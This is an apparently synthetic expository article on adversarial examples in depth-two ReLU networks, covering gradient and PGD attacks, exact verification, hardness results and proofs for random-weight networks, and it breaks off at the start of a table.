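# Adversarial examples in trained depth-two neural networks, and whether they are inevitable

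## What adversarial examples are, and three meanings of "inevitable"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a classifier that got the original right gets the altered version wrong. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to see. The failure is strange because the same classifiers do well on ordinary new images, which is the usual test of whether they have learned the task. Yet most of the images they classify correctly are very close to images they misclassify.

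Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for such inputs by numerical optimisation and found them in every image network they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had trained separately. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients in a similar way to get malicious PDF files past standard detectors.

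Much of the later work concerns deep networks, whose many layers make them hard to analyse mathematically. The simplest non-linear network with the same weakness has a single hidden layer between input and output, and is called depth-two, two-layer or shallow. It is also the only kind of non-linear network for which researchers have proved, in several settings, that training produces the weakness. Researchers disagree about whether the weakness is inevitable, often because they have different claims in mind.

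### The network and its training

A depth-two network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

The network has m hidden neurons, and m is called its width. Neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ (again d numbers), a bias bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ. The activation function σ is here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0). Neuron i is active on an input x when wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive; otherwise it contributes nothing. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class, +1 or −1.

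Training uses n examples xⱼ with labels yⱼ of +1 or −1. The network classifies example j correctly exactly when q = yⱼf(xⱼ) is positive. Each example has a loss that shrinks as q grows, either exp(−q) (the exponential loss) or log(1 + exp(−q)) (the logistic loss). Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all examples by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. Proofs usually analyze gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

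Neither loss ever reaches zero, so larger outputs can always lower it further. Multiplying every weight and bias by a positive number α multiplies f(x) by α² at every input and leaves its sign unchanged. Once the network has all n examples right, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights and biases, without changing any decision. This means we can't tell from the raw size of an output how safe the decision is.

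### How small is small

δ denotes the change to the input, and its size is its Euclidean length ‖δ‖ unless another measure is named. For x + δ to be an adversarial example, the sign of f must change and the true label must stay the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the second condition explicit by comparing the classifier with a second function, the ground truth. Much of the theory replaces this condition with a simpler one. For example, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) requires only that ‖δ‖ be much smaller than ‖x‖. This assumes that such a small change preserves the true label, which is reasonable for photographs because a tiny change does not normally turn one object into another. The assumption fails wherever two classes lie close together.

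To make "much smaller than ‖x‖" precise, theorists usually scale the data so that each coordinate is of order 1, which gives an input with d coordinates a length of about √d. Two inputs of length √d are at most 2√d apart, so a change of order √d is enough to turn an input into one from the opposite class, and to flip the output of any classifier that gives both answers on the data. Since no such classifier can resist changes of a larger order, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, call a network √d-robust at a set of inputs if no perturbation of a smaller order than √d flips its output there.

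With d = 10,000, as in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, the yardstick √d is 100. A perturbation of length 100, spread evenly, changes every coordinate by 1, which is as large as the coordinates themselves, while one of length 1 changes each by only 0.01. The theorems concern growth rates as d increases, so the constants hidden in phrases like "of order √d" still matter for a network of fixed size.

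Experimenters use the same comparison. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) averaged the ratio ‖δ‖/‖x‖ over test images and got about 0.002 for GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier of the time. On average, a perturbation about 0.2% as long as the image was enough to change its classification.

### Estimating the distance to the boundary

The distance to the boundary at x is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the output. Calculus gives a quick estimate of it. For small δ,

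f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f changes with each coordinate. Suppose f(x) is positive. To bring the output down to zero, the second term has to equal −f(x). A dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths, so δ must be at least f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ long, and a δ pointing straight against the gradient needs exactly that length. Hence

distance to the boundary ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

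For a linear function w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the formula is exact. In a depth-two ReLU network, the gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. It stays constant until some neuron switches on or off, so the formula is exact as long as no neuron switches on the way to the boundary.

When neurons do switch, a lemma from Bubeck and colleagues bounds the error. If a step along the gradient should change the output by η, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of the step. One can therefore aim past the boundary by setting η = −2f(x), which doubles the estimated distance. If the gradient varies by less than half its own length within that radius, the new output must have the opposite sign.

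Now suppose f is a random linear function, f(x) = w·x, with d = 10,000. Every coordinate of x is +1 or −1, so x has length 100. The coordinates of w are random with typical size 0.01, so w has length about √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. The output is a sum of 10,000 terms of size about 0.01 with random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving a total of typical size √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Since the output is of order 1 and the gradient has length about 1, the boundary is about 1 away from x, a hundredth of x's length. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, state more generally that for most inputs of length √d, |f(x)| is of the same order as ‖w‖, and a change of length about 1 is enough to cross the boundary.

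So short a step is effective because of its direction. A random perturbation of length 1 moves the output by only about 0.01, because its effects cancel too, so noise would need a length near 100 to have the same effect as the chosen perturbation of length 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) hypothesized that practical networks behave almost linearly, and proposed that the main cause of adversarial examples is many tiny aligned changes adding up. The paper limited the largest change to any one coordinate instead of the Euclidean length, but the reasoning is the same.

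Linearity and high dimension are not quite sufficient, though, because the calculation also depends on w having little to do with x. Suppose the only inputs are u and −u, with ‖u‖ = 100, and w = u/100. Then w has length 1, the outputs are 100 and −100, and the boundary is 100 away from each input, the greatest distance possible. Training makes w depend on the data, so the random example explains how adversarial examples can arise but doesn't show whether they do in a trained network. The angle between the learned rule and the true one also matters. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes that when both rules are linear, a large angle between their weight vectors is enough for adversarial examples to exist, since a perturbation can cross the learned boundary while staying on the correct side of the true one.

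### Output margin is a different thing from distance

The output margin of a network is the smallest value of yⱼf(xⱼ) over the training set. For linear functions with weights of a fixed length, a large margin means that the training points are far from the decision boundary. In networks with a hidden layer, the points can be very close to the boundary even when the margin is large, as a toy example from Vardi and colleagues shows. Here is the example with d = 10,000.

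There are 10,000 training inputs. Input j has the value 100 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. The first 5,000 inputs have label +1, and the rest have label −1. Two networks each have one neuron per training input, and each neuron's output weight is the label of its input.

- In the first network neuron j computes σ(0.02xⱼ − 1), where xⱼ now stands for the j-th coordinate. On its own training input it gets 2 − 1 = 1. On every other training input it gets −1 and is inactive.
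- In the second network neuron j computes σ(0.01xⱼ), with no bias. On its own training input it again gets 1. On every other training input it gets 0, exactly at the threshold.

Both networks output +1 or −1, correctly, on every training input. Both have output margin 1.

In the first network, changing a training input with label +1 by a distance of less than 50 can neither turn off the input's own neuron nor activate any other, so the sign of the output cannot flip. In the second network, the sign flips when 0.04 is added to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative inputs, a perturbation of length 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.8. Each of the 5,000 negative neurons then produces 0.0004, and together they subtract 2 from the output, which falls from 1 to −1. Both networks have the same output margin, but the second has smaller weights. Training tends to favor small weights at a given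 margin, and the proofs about trained networks start from this tendency.

The first-order estimate also fails on the second network. Only one neuron is active at the training input, so the gradient there has length 0.01 and the formula gives a distance of 100 to the boundary. The gradient does not reflect the 5,000 neurons that are exactly at their threshold and switch on with the slightest perturbation. The estimate is reliable only where the gradient stays roughly constant near the input.

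### Three claims under one word

"Adversarial examples are inevitable" can mean at least three things:

- (a) every reasonably accurate classifier on this data has them;
- (b) every network of a given size that fits the data has them;
- (c) the networks that ordinary training finds have them, though robust networks exist.

Claim (a) concerns the data alone. It is clearly true where inputs of opposite classes lie close together, as *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) points out. It is also true, though less obviously, for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. If a region covers half of the sphere of radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions, about 99.9 per cent of the sphere lies within distance 3 of that region. So however a classifier splits the sphere into two halves, nearly every input is within distance 3 of one that gets the opposite answer.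 Montanari and Wu observe that this geometry explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why they are so easy to find.

A single accurate classifier with distances of order √d refutes (a) for its data. The first network in the toy example is such a classifier at its training inputs. For training inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, Vardi and colleagues construct a depth-two network that is √d-robust at every one of them. But no classifier that splits the sphere into sizeable parts can be robust at fresh inputs from it, so any claim that (a) is true or false has to specify the inputs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) similarly calls its own title question ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data distribution, the strength of the adversary and the way of measuring perturbations, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

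*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated, meaning that most of the probability sits in a small part of the space. Probabilists also use "concentration" for the property of the sphere just described, which has the opposite consequence. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which surveys both groups of results, uses the clearer term "localized" for data on which adversarial examples are avoidable. The 2023 paper also illustrates why (a) must mention accuracy. If 95 per cent of the pictures show dogs and 5 per cent show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust.

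Claim (b) concerns capacity. Its best-known form is a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, about a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. They scale the inputs to length about 1 instead of √d and assign the labels at random. They conjecture that, with high probability, any depth-two network of width m that fits n such examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). With a hundred examples per neuron, the constant would be at least of order 10. Keeping it at order 1 would take roughly one neuron per example, though about n/d neurons are enough to fit the data. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up the conjecture for weights of any size.

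Refuting (b) requires a network of the stated width that fits the data and is still robust. However, the conjecture does not imply (b). If a network with Lipschitz constant L outputs +1 or −1 on each training input, its output cannot change sign within distance 1/L of any of them, so a small L guarantees robustness. A large L removes this guarantee but does not show that the network lacks robustness, because L is the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from a typical input.

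Claim (c) is about training, and Goodfellow and colleagues separated it from the other two in 2014. A network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate practically any function, including one that stays flat around every training point, but that doesn't determine whether training finds such a function. A proof of (c) therefore has to show both that a robust network exists and that every network training could converge to is fragile. Vardi and colleagues did this for training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and Frei and colleagues did it for fresh inputs from clustered data. When the clusters are tight, the data can hardly be the cause of the fragility, because copying the label of the nearest training example withstands perturbations of order √d, while the trained network does not.

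One can refute (c) in a given setting by showing either that training ends at a robust network or that no robust network exists. In the second case, the problem comes from the data or the width. Changing the training set-up can remove the problem without refuting the theorem. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), for example, replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version of it steers gradient flow towards robust networks on clustered data.

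The three claims also differ in which remedies could work. If (a) holds, no redesign of the classifier helps, and if (b) holds, a wider network might. If (c) holds, a different way of training might help, but extra width may not. In the setting of Frei and colleagues, extra width provably doesn't help, because their result covers every width.

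## How adversarial examples are found, and how their absence is checked

The search methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work by hand. This one has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 4σ(x₁) + 4σ(x₂) − σ(x₂ + 3).

When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, all three neurons are active and f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3. When x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, neuron 1 contributes nothing and f(x) = 3x₂ − 3. The example uses two inputs with label +1, (1, 1) and (0.5, 2). With only two coordinates, the perturbations can't be small relative to the input, so only the mechanics apply to larger networks.

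### One step along the gradient

At (1, 1) the output is 4 and the gradient is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is 4/5 = 0.8. A step of that length directly against the gradient changes the input by (−0.64, −0.48) and lands on (0.36, 0.52), where the output is zero, and a slightly longer step makes it negative. No neuron switches within distance 1 of (1, 1), so 0.8 is the true distance.

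The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. For an input with a positive output, it sets

δ = −ε · sign(∇f(x)),

which moves every coordinate by the same amount ε. A linear function then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, here 7ε. The output at (1, 1) reaches zero at ε = 4/7, or about 0.57. The Euclidean length of that step is 0.81, slightly more than before, but if the limit is on the largest change to any one coordinate, no other step does better on a linear function.

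At (0.5, 2) both versions fail. The output is 5 and the gradient is again (4, 3), so the estimated distance is 1. The step leads to (−0.3, 1.4), where the output is 1.2 instead of 0. Neuron 1 switches off on the way, at x₁ = 0, so its contribution falls from 2 to 0, while the estimate assumes a fall of 3.2. The sign step, with ε = 5/7, fails for the same reason and leaves the output at about 0.86.

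Doubling the step, as in the lemma of Bubeck and colleagues, flips the sign here with a perturbation of length 2. The lemma doesn't guarantee the flip, because the gradient changes by 4/5 of its length along the way and the lemma requires a change of less than half. Bubeck and colleagues proved that for wide networks with random weights, the gradient changes much less and one step is enough.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

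The natural repair is to take a shorter step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this while keeping the perturbation within a chosen radius ε. It usually starts from δ = 0, and for an input with a positive output each step is

δ ← P(δ − α · ∇f(x + δ) / ‖∇f(x + δ)‖).

Here α is the step size, and the projection P moves its argument to the nearest point within the allowed radius. For Euclidean length, P shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer. In the version that limits each coordinate, the sign of the gradient replaces the normalised gradient, and P clips every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. Implementations usually step along the gradient of the loss instead. With two classes and the losses used here, the steps have the same direction, because the loss rises exactly when the label times the output falls.

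The following run starts at (0.5, 2) with α = 0.5 and ε = 1.2.

| Step | δ before projection | δ after projection | Neuron 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.40, −0.30) | unchanged | on | 2.50 |
| 2 | (−0.80, −0.60) | unchanged | off | 1.20 |
| 3 | (−0.80, −1.10) | (−0.71, −0.97) | off | 0.09 |
| 4 | (−0.71, −1.47) | (−0.52, −1.08) | off | −0.25 |

Once neuron 1 is off, the gradient is (0, 3), so PGD stops making unnecessary changes to x₁. The fourth step flips the output. This proves that an adversarial example exists within distance 1.2, which anyone can confirm by evaluating the network once, but not that 1.2 is the smallest possible distance.

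If ε is reduced to 1.12 and α stays at 0.5, PGD never succeeds. Neuron 1 keeps switching on and off, and the output ends up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.22. Yet the perturbation (−0.5, −1.002) is just under 1.12 long and makes the output negative. With α = 0.01, PGD does flip the sign, after 126 steps. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within ε, since a different step size or starting point might have succeeded.

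Loops like this are common in practice. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, studied the version of PGD that limits the change to each coordinate. On an undefended ResNet50, a deep image classifier, it needed a median of three steps, but some images take thousands, and the usual advice is to allow at least 1,000. Runs that fail often return to a perturbation they have already visited. Each step depends only on the current point, so these runs then repeat the same loop. Stopping them early doesn't change the result, and it reduced the computation by up to 96 per cent.

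Doldo and colleagues observed that loops often form when an input is robust, but the run with radius 1.12 loops next to an adversarial example. A loop therefore shows only that the run it occurs in will not find an adversarial example.

The same asymmetry affects published robustness figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that no allowed perturbation flips. An attack can only overestimate this share, because an input counts as robust whenever the attack fails to find a perturbation that flips it. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, plain PGD usually gives a figure within one percentage point of the one from an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation. This agreement is reassuring about PGD as an attack, but both figures are upper limits, so it doesn't show how far below them the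 true value lies.

### Gradients that mislead

An attack can also fail because the computed gradient is zero. Multiplying every weight and bias of the small network by 10 raises the output at (0.5, 2) from 5 to 500 and leaves every decision unchanged. The exponential loss becomes exp(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero along with its gradient. PGD on this loss never moves, although the adversarial examples are still in the same places. The attack works again if it follows the gradient of f instead.

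The gradient is also misleading in the previous section's toy network without biases, even though that network was not designed to resist attack. At a training input, the 5,000 neurons of the opposite class are exactly at their thresholds. Software normally treats the slope of a ReLU there as zero, so the gradient leaves these neurons out. A tiny random shift before the first step switches on about half of them, and PGD with small steps then finds an input with the opposite classification at a distance of about 2.

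Some defences appeared to succeed because of such effects. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on inputs altered by a one-step attack, and the networks became fairly resistant to one-step attacks. As Bubeck and colleagues recount, Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that attacks with several steps still succeed against these networks, just as PGD succeeds at (0.5, 2) where a single step fails. Papernot and colleagues (2017) and Athalye and colleagues (2018) investigated the broader problem of gradient obfuscation, in which a defence spoils the gradient without moving the decision boundary far away.

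If each input is rounded to a coarse grid before it enters the network, the output is the same for all inputs that round to the same grid point. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, but the decision boundary moves by no more than the rounding error. An attacker can ignore the rounding, use the gradient of the network behind it to find a candidate adversarial example, and test that candidate on the full system. A defence that has only withstood gradient attacks may therefore have made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

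### Exact search

To show that no adversarial example exists within some distance, a method has to cover every perturbation up to that length. This is possible for ReLU networks because they are linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. The method then has to determine which neurons are on.

Mixed-integer programming handles such problems. It minimises a quantity under linear constraints while requiring some of the variables to be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding that gives each neuron one variable z, equal to 0 or 1, and two ordinary variables u and s:

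w·x + b = u − s,  0 ≤ u ≤ M(1 − z),  0 ≤ s ≤ Mz.

If z = 0, then s must be 0 and u equals w·x + b, so the neuron is active. If z = 1, then u must be 0 and the neuron is off. Either way, u is the neuron's output. The constant M must be at least as large as |w·x + b| for every input in the region searched, so that region must be bounded.

For an input x with a positive output, the program finds the smallest δ that satisfies these constraints and makes the network's output at x + δ at most zero. The size of that δ is the true distance from x to the boundary. *FormuEvo* (2026) gives the standard form for classifiers with several classes, which measures δ by the sum of the absolute values of its entries and requires a chosen wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. That objective can be written with linear constraints. Using squared Euclidean length instead makes the objective quadratic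 but leaves the on/off choices unchanged.

For the small network at (0.5, 2) one can solve the program by listing the patterns.

| Active neurons | Nearest point with output ≤ 0 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 1) | 1.118 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1) | 1.118 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, 0) | 2 |
| 3 only | (0, 0) | 2.062 |

Neuron 3 is off only when x₂ is below −3, which is at least 5 away from the original input, and no input turns neuron 2 on and neuron 3 off. The true distance to the boundary is therefore √1.25, or about 1.118. The nearest boundary point lies where neuron 1 switches, and neither the gradient before the switch nor the gradient after it points there.

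A successful attack reduces the work in this search. PGD has already found a flip at distance 1.2, so the nearest flip is at most 1.2 from the input. Within that disc, x₂ is at least 0.8, which keeps neurons 2 and 3 on. Only neuron 1 needs a 0-or-1 variable, so the search has two on/off patterns to check instead of eight.

Reports of what exact solvers can handle differ so much because the difficulty depends on how many neurons can switch on or off within the radius, and a wide network with a small radius may have few of them. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes exact methods as workable only for very small networks, noting that Reluplex, an early solver, could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports success on networks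 with hundreds of thousands of units, using tighter bounds that reduce the number of 0-or-1 variables. Finding the smallest perturbation with no limit on its size is harder, because few neurons can be shown in advance not to switch. In *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021), such problems were manageable only for the smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

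### How hard the exact problem is

With m neurons and at least as many inputs, all 2ᵐ patterns can occur, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Fewer patterns are possible when the number of inputs, d, is smaller than m. Each neuron switches along a flat surface (a line, when d = 2), and m such surfaces cut the input space into at most order mᵈ pieces, each with one pattern. A thousand neurons make at most 500,501 pieces with two inputs, but they can make more than 10²³ with ten.

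Sälzer and Lange proved that no clever method can avoid the difficulty altogether, unless P = NP. They repaired gaps in earlier proofs for general networks and showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Their construction starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not-B or C". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses is a standard hard problem. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each of the formula's v variables, and computes

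(the sum over variables of σ(½ − xᵢ) + σ(xᵢ − ½)) − (the sum over clauses of σ(1 − the clause's three terms)),

where a term is xᵢ, or 1 − xᵢ if the clause negates the variable. The two neurons for a variable add up to |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. Each clause neuron subtracts something unless the clause's terms add up to at least 1. So the output reaches v/2 only at a true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause.

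This problem can be restated as a search for an adversarial example. The allowed inputs are those within ½, in each coordinate, of the centre, the point whose coordinates are all ½. The network outputs 0 at the centre. If the formula has no solution and every clause uses three different variables, a short calculation shows that the output never exceeds v/2 − 1. If we subtract v/2 − ½ from the output, the question becomes whether changing each coordinate of the centre by at most ½ can flip the output's sign.

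Checking is easier when a network has few inputs, but the time needed can still grow quickly with their number. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that checks every piece separately, in about mᵈ steps times a polynomial in the network's size. They show that this is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logical problem above needs time exponential in the number of variables. Their proof builds a network with r inputs whose maximum shows whether a graph contains r mutually connected points, one of each colour. Finding such groups already takes time whose exponent grows with r, so finding the network's maximum does too. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) notes that even approximating the smallest perturbation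 is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

All these results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built from formulas and graphs rather than trained ones, so they don't show that trained networks are hard to check. The theorems about trained networks can avoid searching for a perturbation because they derive one from what training does to the weights, in some cases using only the training data.

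Wurm (2026) classifies a wider range of such questions in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete, so every "yes" has a short proof. Deciding whether all allowed inputs produce permitted outputs is co-NP-complete, so every violation has a short proof, but safety does not in general unless NP equals co-NP. Wurm's hardness constructions use networks with two hidden layers, so Sälzer and Lange's proof is still the relevant one for depth-two networks.

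Wurm also considers whether a network is vulnerable at every input in a given region, meaning that for every x in the region, some allowed δ, which may depend on x, changes the predicted class. Wurm shows that this problem belongs to Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above co-NP, and concludes that certifying such general weakness is harder than certifying robustness at one input. But membership in Π₂ᵖ only limits how hard the problem can be, and Wurm leaves open whether it is among the hardest in the class, so the conclusion doesn't follow yet. In practice, an attack that succeeds on every test image shows that the network is vulnerable at those images, but not whether it is vulnerable everywhere else in the region.

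### A quick lower bound from the Lipschitz constant

Many uses don't need the exact distance, only a guarantee that no flip occurs within some radius. The Lipschitz constant L provides one. A flip has to change the output by at least |f(x)|, hence

distance to the boundary ≥ |f(x)| / L.

This is the simplest certificate. For a ReLU network, L is the length of the longest gradient on any linear piece. In the small network L is 5, so the bound at (1, 1) is 4/5 = 0.8, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The bound is much looser at (−1, 3), where the output is 6. It gives 6/5 = 1.2, but the boundary is 2 away because neuron 1 is off and the local slope is only 3.

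In high dimension, a bound based on the network's steepest slope anywhere can be far too small. In the previous section's toy network with biases, neuron j computes σ(0.02xⱼ − 1), and the network withstands every perturbation shorter than 50 at its training inputs. Its slope is steepest where all 10,000 neurons are on, and there it equals 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. Since the outputs are ±1, the bound certifies a distance of only 0.5. But all the neurons are on only where every coordinate exceeds 50, which requires an input longer than 5,000, and the training inputs have length 100. Within distance 50 of a training input, the steepest slope is 0.02, and using that slope instead raises the certified distance to 50.

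Computing L exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, a result that Froese and colleagues recount and extend to other ways of measuring length. Any overestimate of L gives a valid but weaker certificate. The easiest overestimate is the sum of |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ over all neurons. For the small network it gives 9 instead of 5, because it does not account for the partial cancellation between neurons 2 and 3. Some training methods keep such overestimates small to make the certificates useful.

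A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip, and a certificate gives a lower bound. At (0.5, 2), the Lipschitz bound rules out any flip within distance 1, and PGD found one at distance 1.2, so no exact solver is needed for a radius below 1 or above 1.2. If an attack finds a flip inside a certified radius, the certificate or the code that produced it must be wrong.

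## Proofs for random weights and for weights that training barely moves

The first proofs about depth-two networks concern untrained networks, whose weights are all random. Such a network classifies no better than chance, so an adversarial example here is a small perturbation that flips the sign of the output. The proofs are still relevant to trained networks because training starts from random weights and, in a very wide network, can fit the data while barely changing those weights.

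### Why a step of length 1 is enough

Suppose the input x has d = 10,000 coordinates and length √d = 100. Bubeck and colleagues studied a network without biases in which each weight vector wᵢ is drawn from N(0, I/d). The coordinates of wᵢ are therefore independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and its length is about 1. Each output weight is independently +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. For this network, the argument has three steps.

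1. The output is of order 1. Each wᵢ·x is a Gaussian number with variance 1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so σ(wᵢ·x)² averages ½. The output adds up m such terms, each multiplied by ±1/√m, so its variance is m × ½ × 1/m = ½ and its typical size is √½, or about 0.7.
2. The gradient has length of order 1. It is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, which are about half of the m. Each term has squared length 1/m, and the random signs make the cross terms cancel on average. The squared length of the sum is therefore about m/2 × 1/m = ½, and the length is again about 0.7.
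3. The gradient hardly changes within a constant distance of x. A perturbation of length 1 typically changes wᵢ·x by only 0.01, so it can switch only those neurons that were already very close to their threshold. If the perturbation has nothing to do with the weights, about 0.3 per cent of the neurons switch. This changes the gradient by a vector of length about √0.003, or 0.06, which is 8 per cent of the gradient's own length.

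The distance to the boundary is therefore about 0.7/0.7 = 1, a hundredth of the length of x. This distance varies between random networks roughly like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, so a step of length 2 flips the sign of the output about 95 per cent of the time.

The step can be so short because the gradient is almost exactly perpendicular to the input x. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so if a gradient of length 0.7 pointed straight along x, the output would be 70 and the boundary would be 100 away. The random network's output is only 0.7.

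Bubeck and colleagues point out that for the ReLU, a step along the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all neurons, active or not, would also work. This direction does not depend on x, so it is a universal perturbation, meaning that it flips the output on many inputs. The sum has length about 1, and the output changes by about 0.5 per unit of length along it, compared with 0.7 along the gradient. A typical flip therefore takes a step of about 1.4 instead of 1. The attacker only has to subtract the step from inputs with a positive output and add it to the others.

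### Perturbations that depend on the weights

The estimate in step 3 holds for a perturbation chosen independently of the weights, but an attacker computes the gradient from the weights. A proof must account for this dependence, and how it does so determines which widths and activations it covers.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof that measures perturbations by Euclidean length. Shamir and colleagues had shown in 2019 that changing a few coordinates can flip a ReLU network's classification, but those changes may be very large. For example, if a linear classifier has an output of 1 and 10,000 weights no larger than 0.01 in absolute value, bringing the output to zero by changing only three coordinates requires changing at least one of them by 33 or more, even if the original coordinates all lie between −1 and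 1.

Daniely and Schacham assumed that the width m grows with d but is much smaller than d. Their proof requires that the gradient never become short, though it may change. If m = 100 and d = 10,000, for example, the 100 random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so any sum of them has a length within about 10 per cent of what exactly perpendicular vectors would give. The gradient can then become short only if most of the active neurons switch off.

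That requires a long move. Because the wᵢ are nearly perpendicular, when the input moves by a distance of 1, the squared changes in all the wᵢ·x add up to at most about 1.2. Such a move can switch off at most about 18 of the 50 active neurons, even if it targets the ones closest to their thresholds. The remaining 32 still give a gradient of length at least 0.5. Following the gradient downhill along a path of length 1.5, with the direction continually updated, lowers the output by at least about 0.8, which is more than the output's typical size. In general, Daniely and Schacham prove that a path of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the output's sign.

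For any distribution of inputs, most such networks have most inputs this close to the boundary, so they are fragile even on data for which a robust classifier exists. The geometric argument about the sphere instead attributes fragility to the inputs.

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the limit on the width was unnecessary, and Bubeck and colleagues proved much of this. They showed that the gradient stays nearly constant over all perturbations up to a given length, so one step suffices. To do this, they laid a fine grid over these perturbations, showed that the gradient is nearly unchanged at every grid point, and then bounded how much it can differ between a grid point and its surroundings. The last part is easy for smooth activations because their slope changes gradually, so the gradient varies less between neighbouring points on a finer grid.

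The ReLU makes the last part hard because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Even a tiny move may switch a neuron and make the gradient jump, so Bubeck and colleagues counted the neurons that can switch. With high probability, at most 4d neurons can switch very close to any grid point. Even the worst choice of 4d neurons contributes only about √(d/m) to the gradient, up to a logarithmic factor. This is small if the width m is much larger than d, so their theorem for the ReLU requires a width of at least order d·log²d and does not cover widths close to d.

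The theorem also requires a width well below exp(d^0.24). With d = 10,000 and every unspecified constant set to 1, the lower limit is about 850,000 neurons and the upper limit about 9,100, so no width qualifies. The theorem describes what happens as d grows, so simulations are a better guide at ordinary sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each size and tried 100 inputs on each. Whenever d and m were both above 50, one gradient step flipped every input. The search allowed steps up to about 14 long, which is longer than an input with 50 coordinates, so the success rate alone is weak evidence for small d. But the average step needed stayed roughly constant as d and m grew, as the theory predicts.

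Montanari and Wu removed every limit on the width except that it must grow with d. They only had to show that the network is nearly linear along the one direction the attacker uses. This direction depends on the weights, which complicates the proof, so they split each wᵢ into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. Which neurons are active at x depends only on the m numbers wᵢ·x. The perpendicular parts are independent of these numbers, so one can fix the numbers first and then draw the perpendicular parts afresh. The gradient then splits into a part along x, with length of order 0.01 when d = 10,000, and a random perpendicular part with length of order 1. By repeating this argument, Montanari and Wu describe how the outputs before and after the step vary together.

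Their theorem covers almost every activation in use. The activation must be continuous and not constant, and its slope must exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. This generality comes with a weaker guarantee. The general theorem shows that the probability of success tends to 1 but gives no rate. A second theorem, for activations with a bounded slope, gives a rate, but its bound on the probability of failure contains a term that shrinks only like d^(−1/4). At d = 10,000, this term is still 0.1 before multiplying by its constants.

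| Proof | Activation | Width m | Attack |
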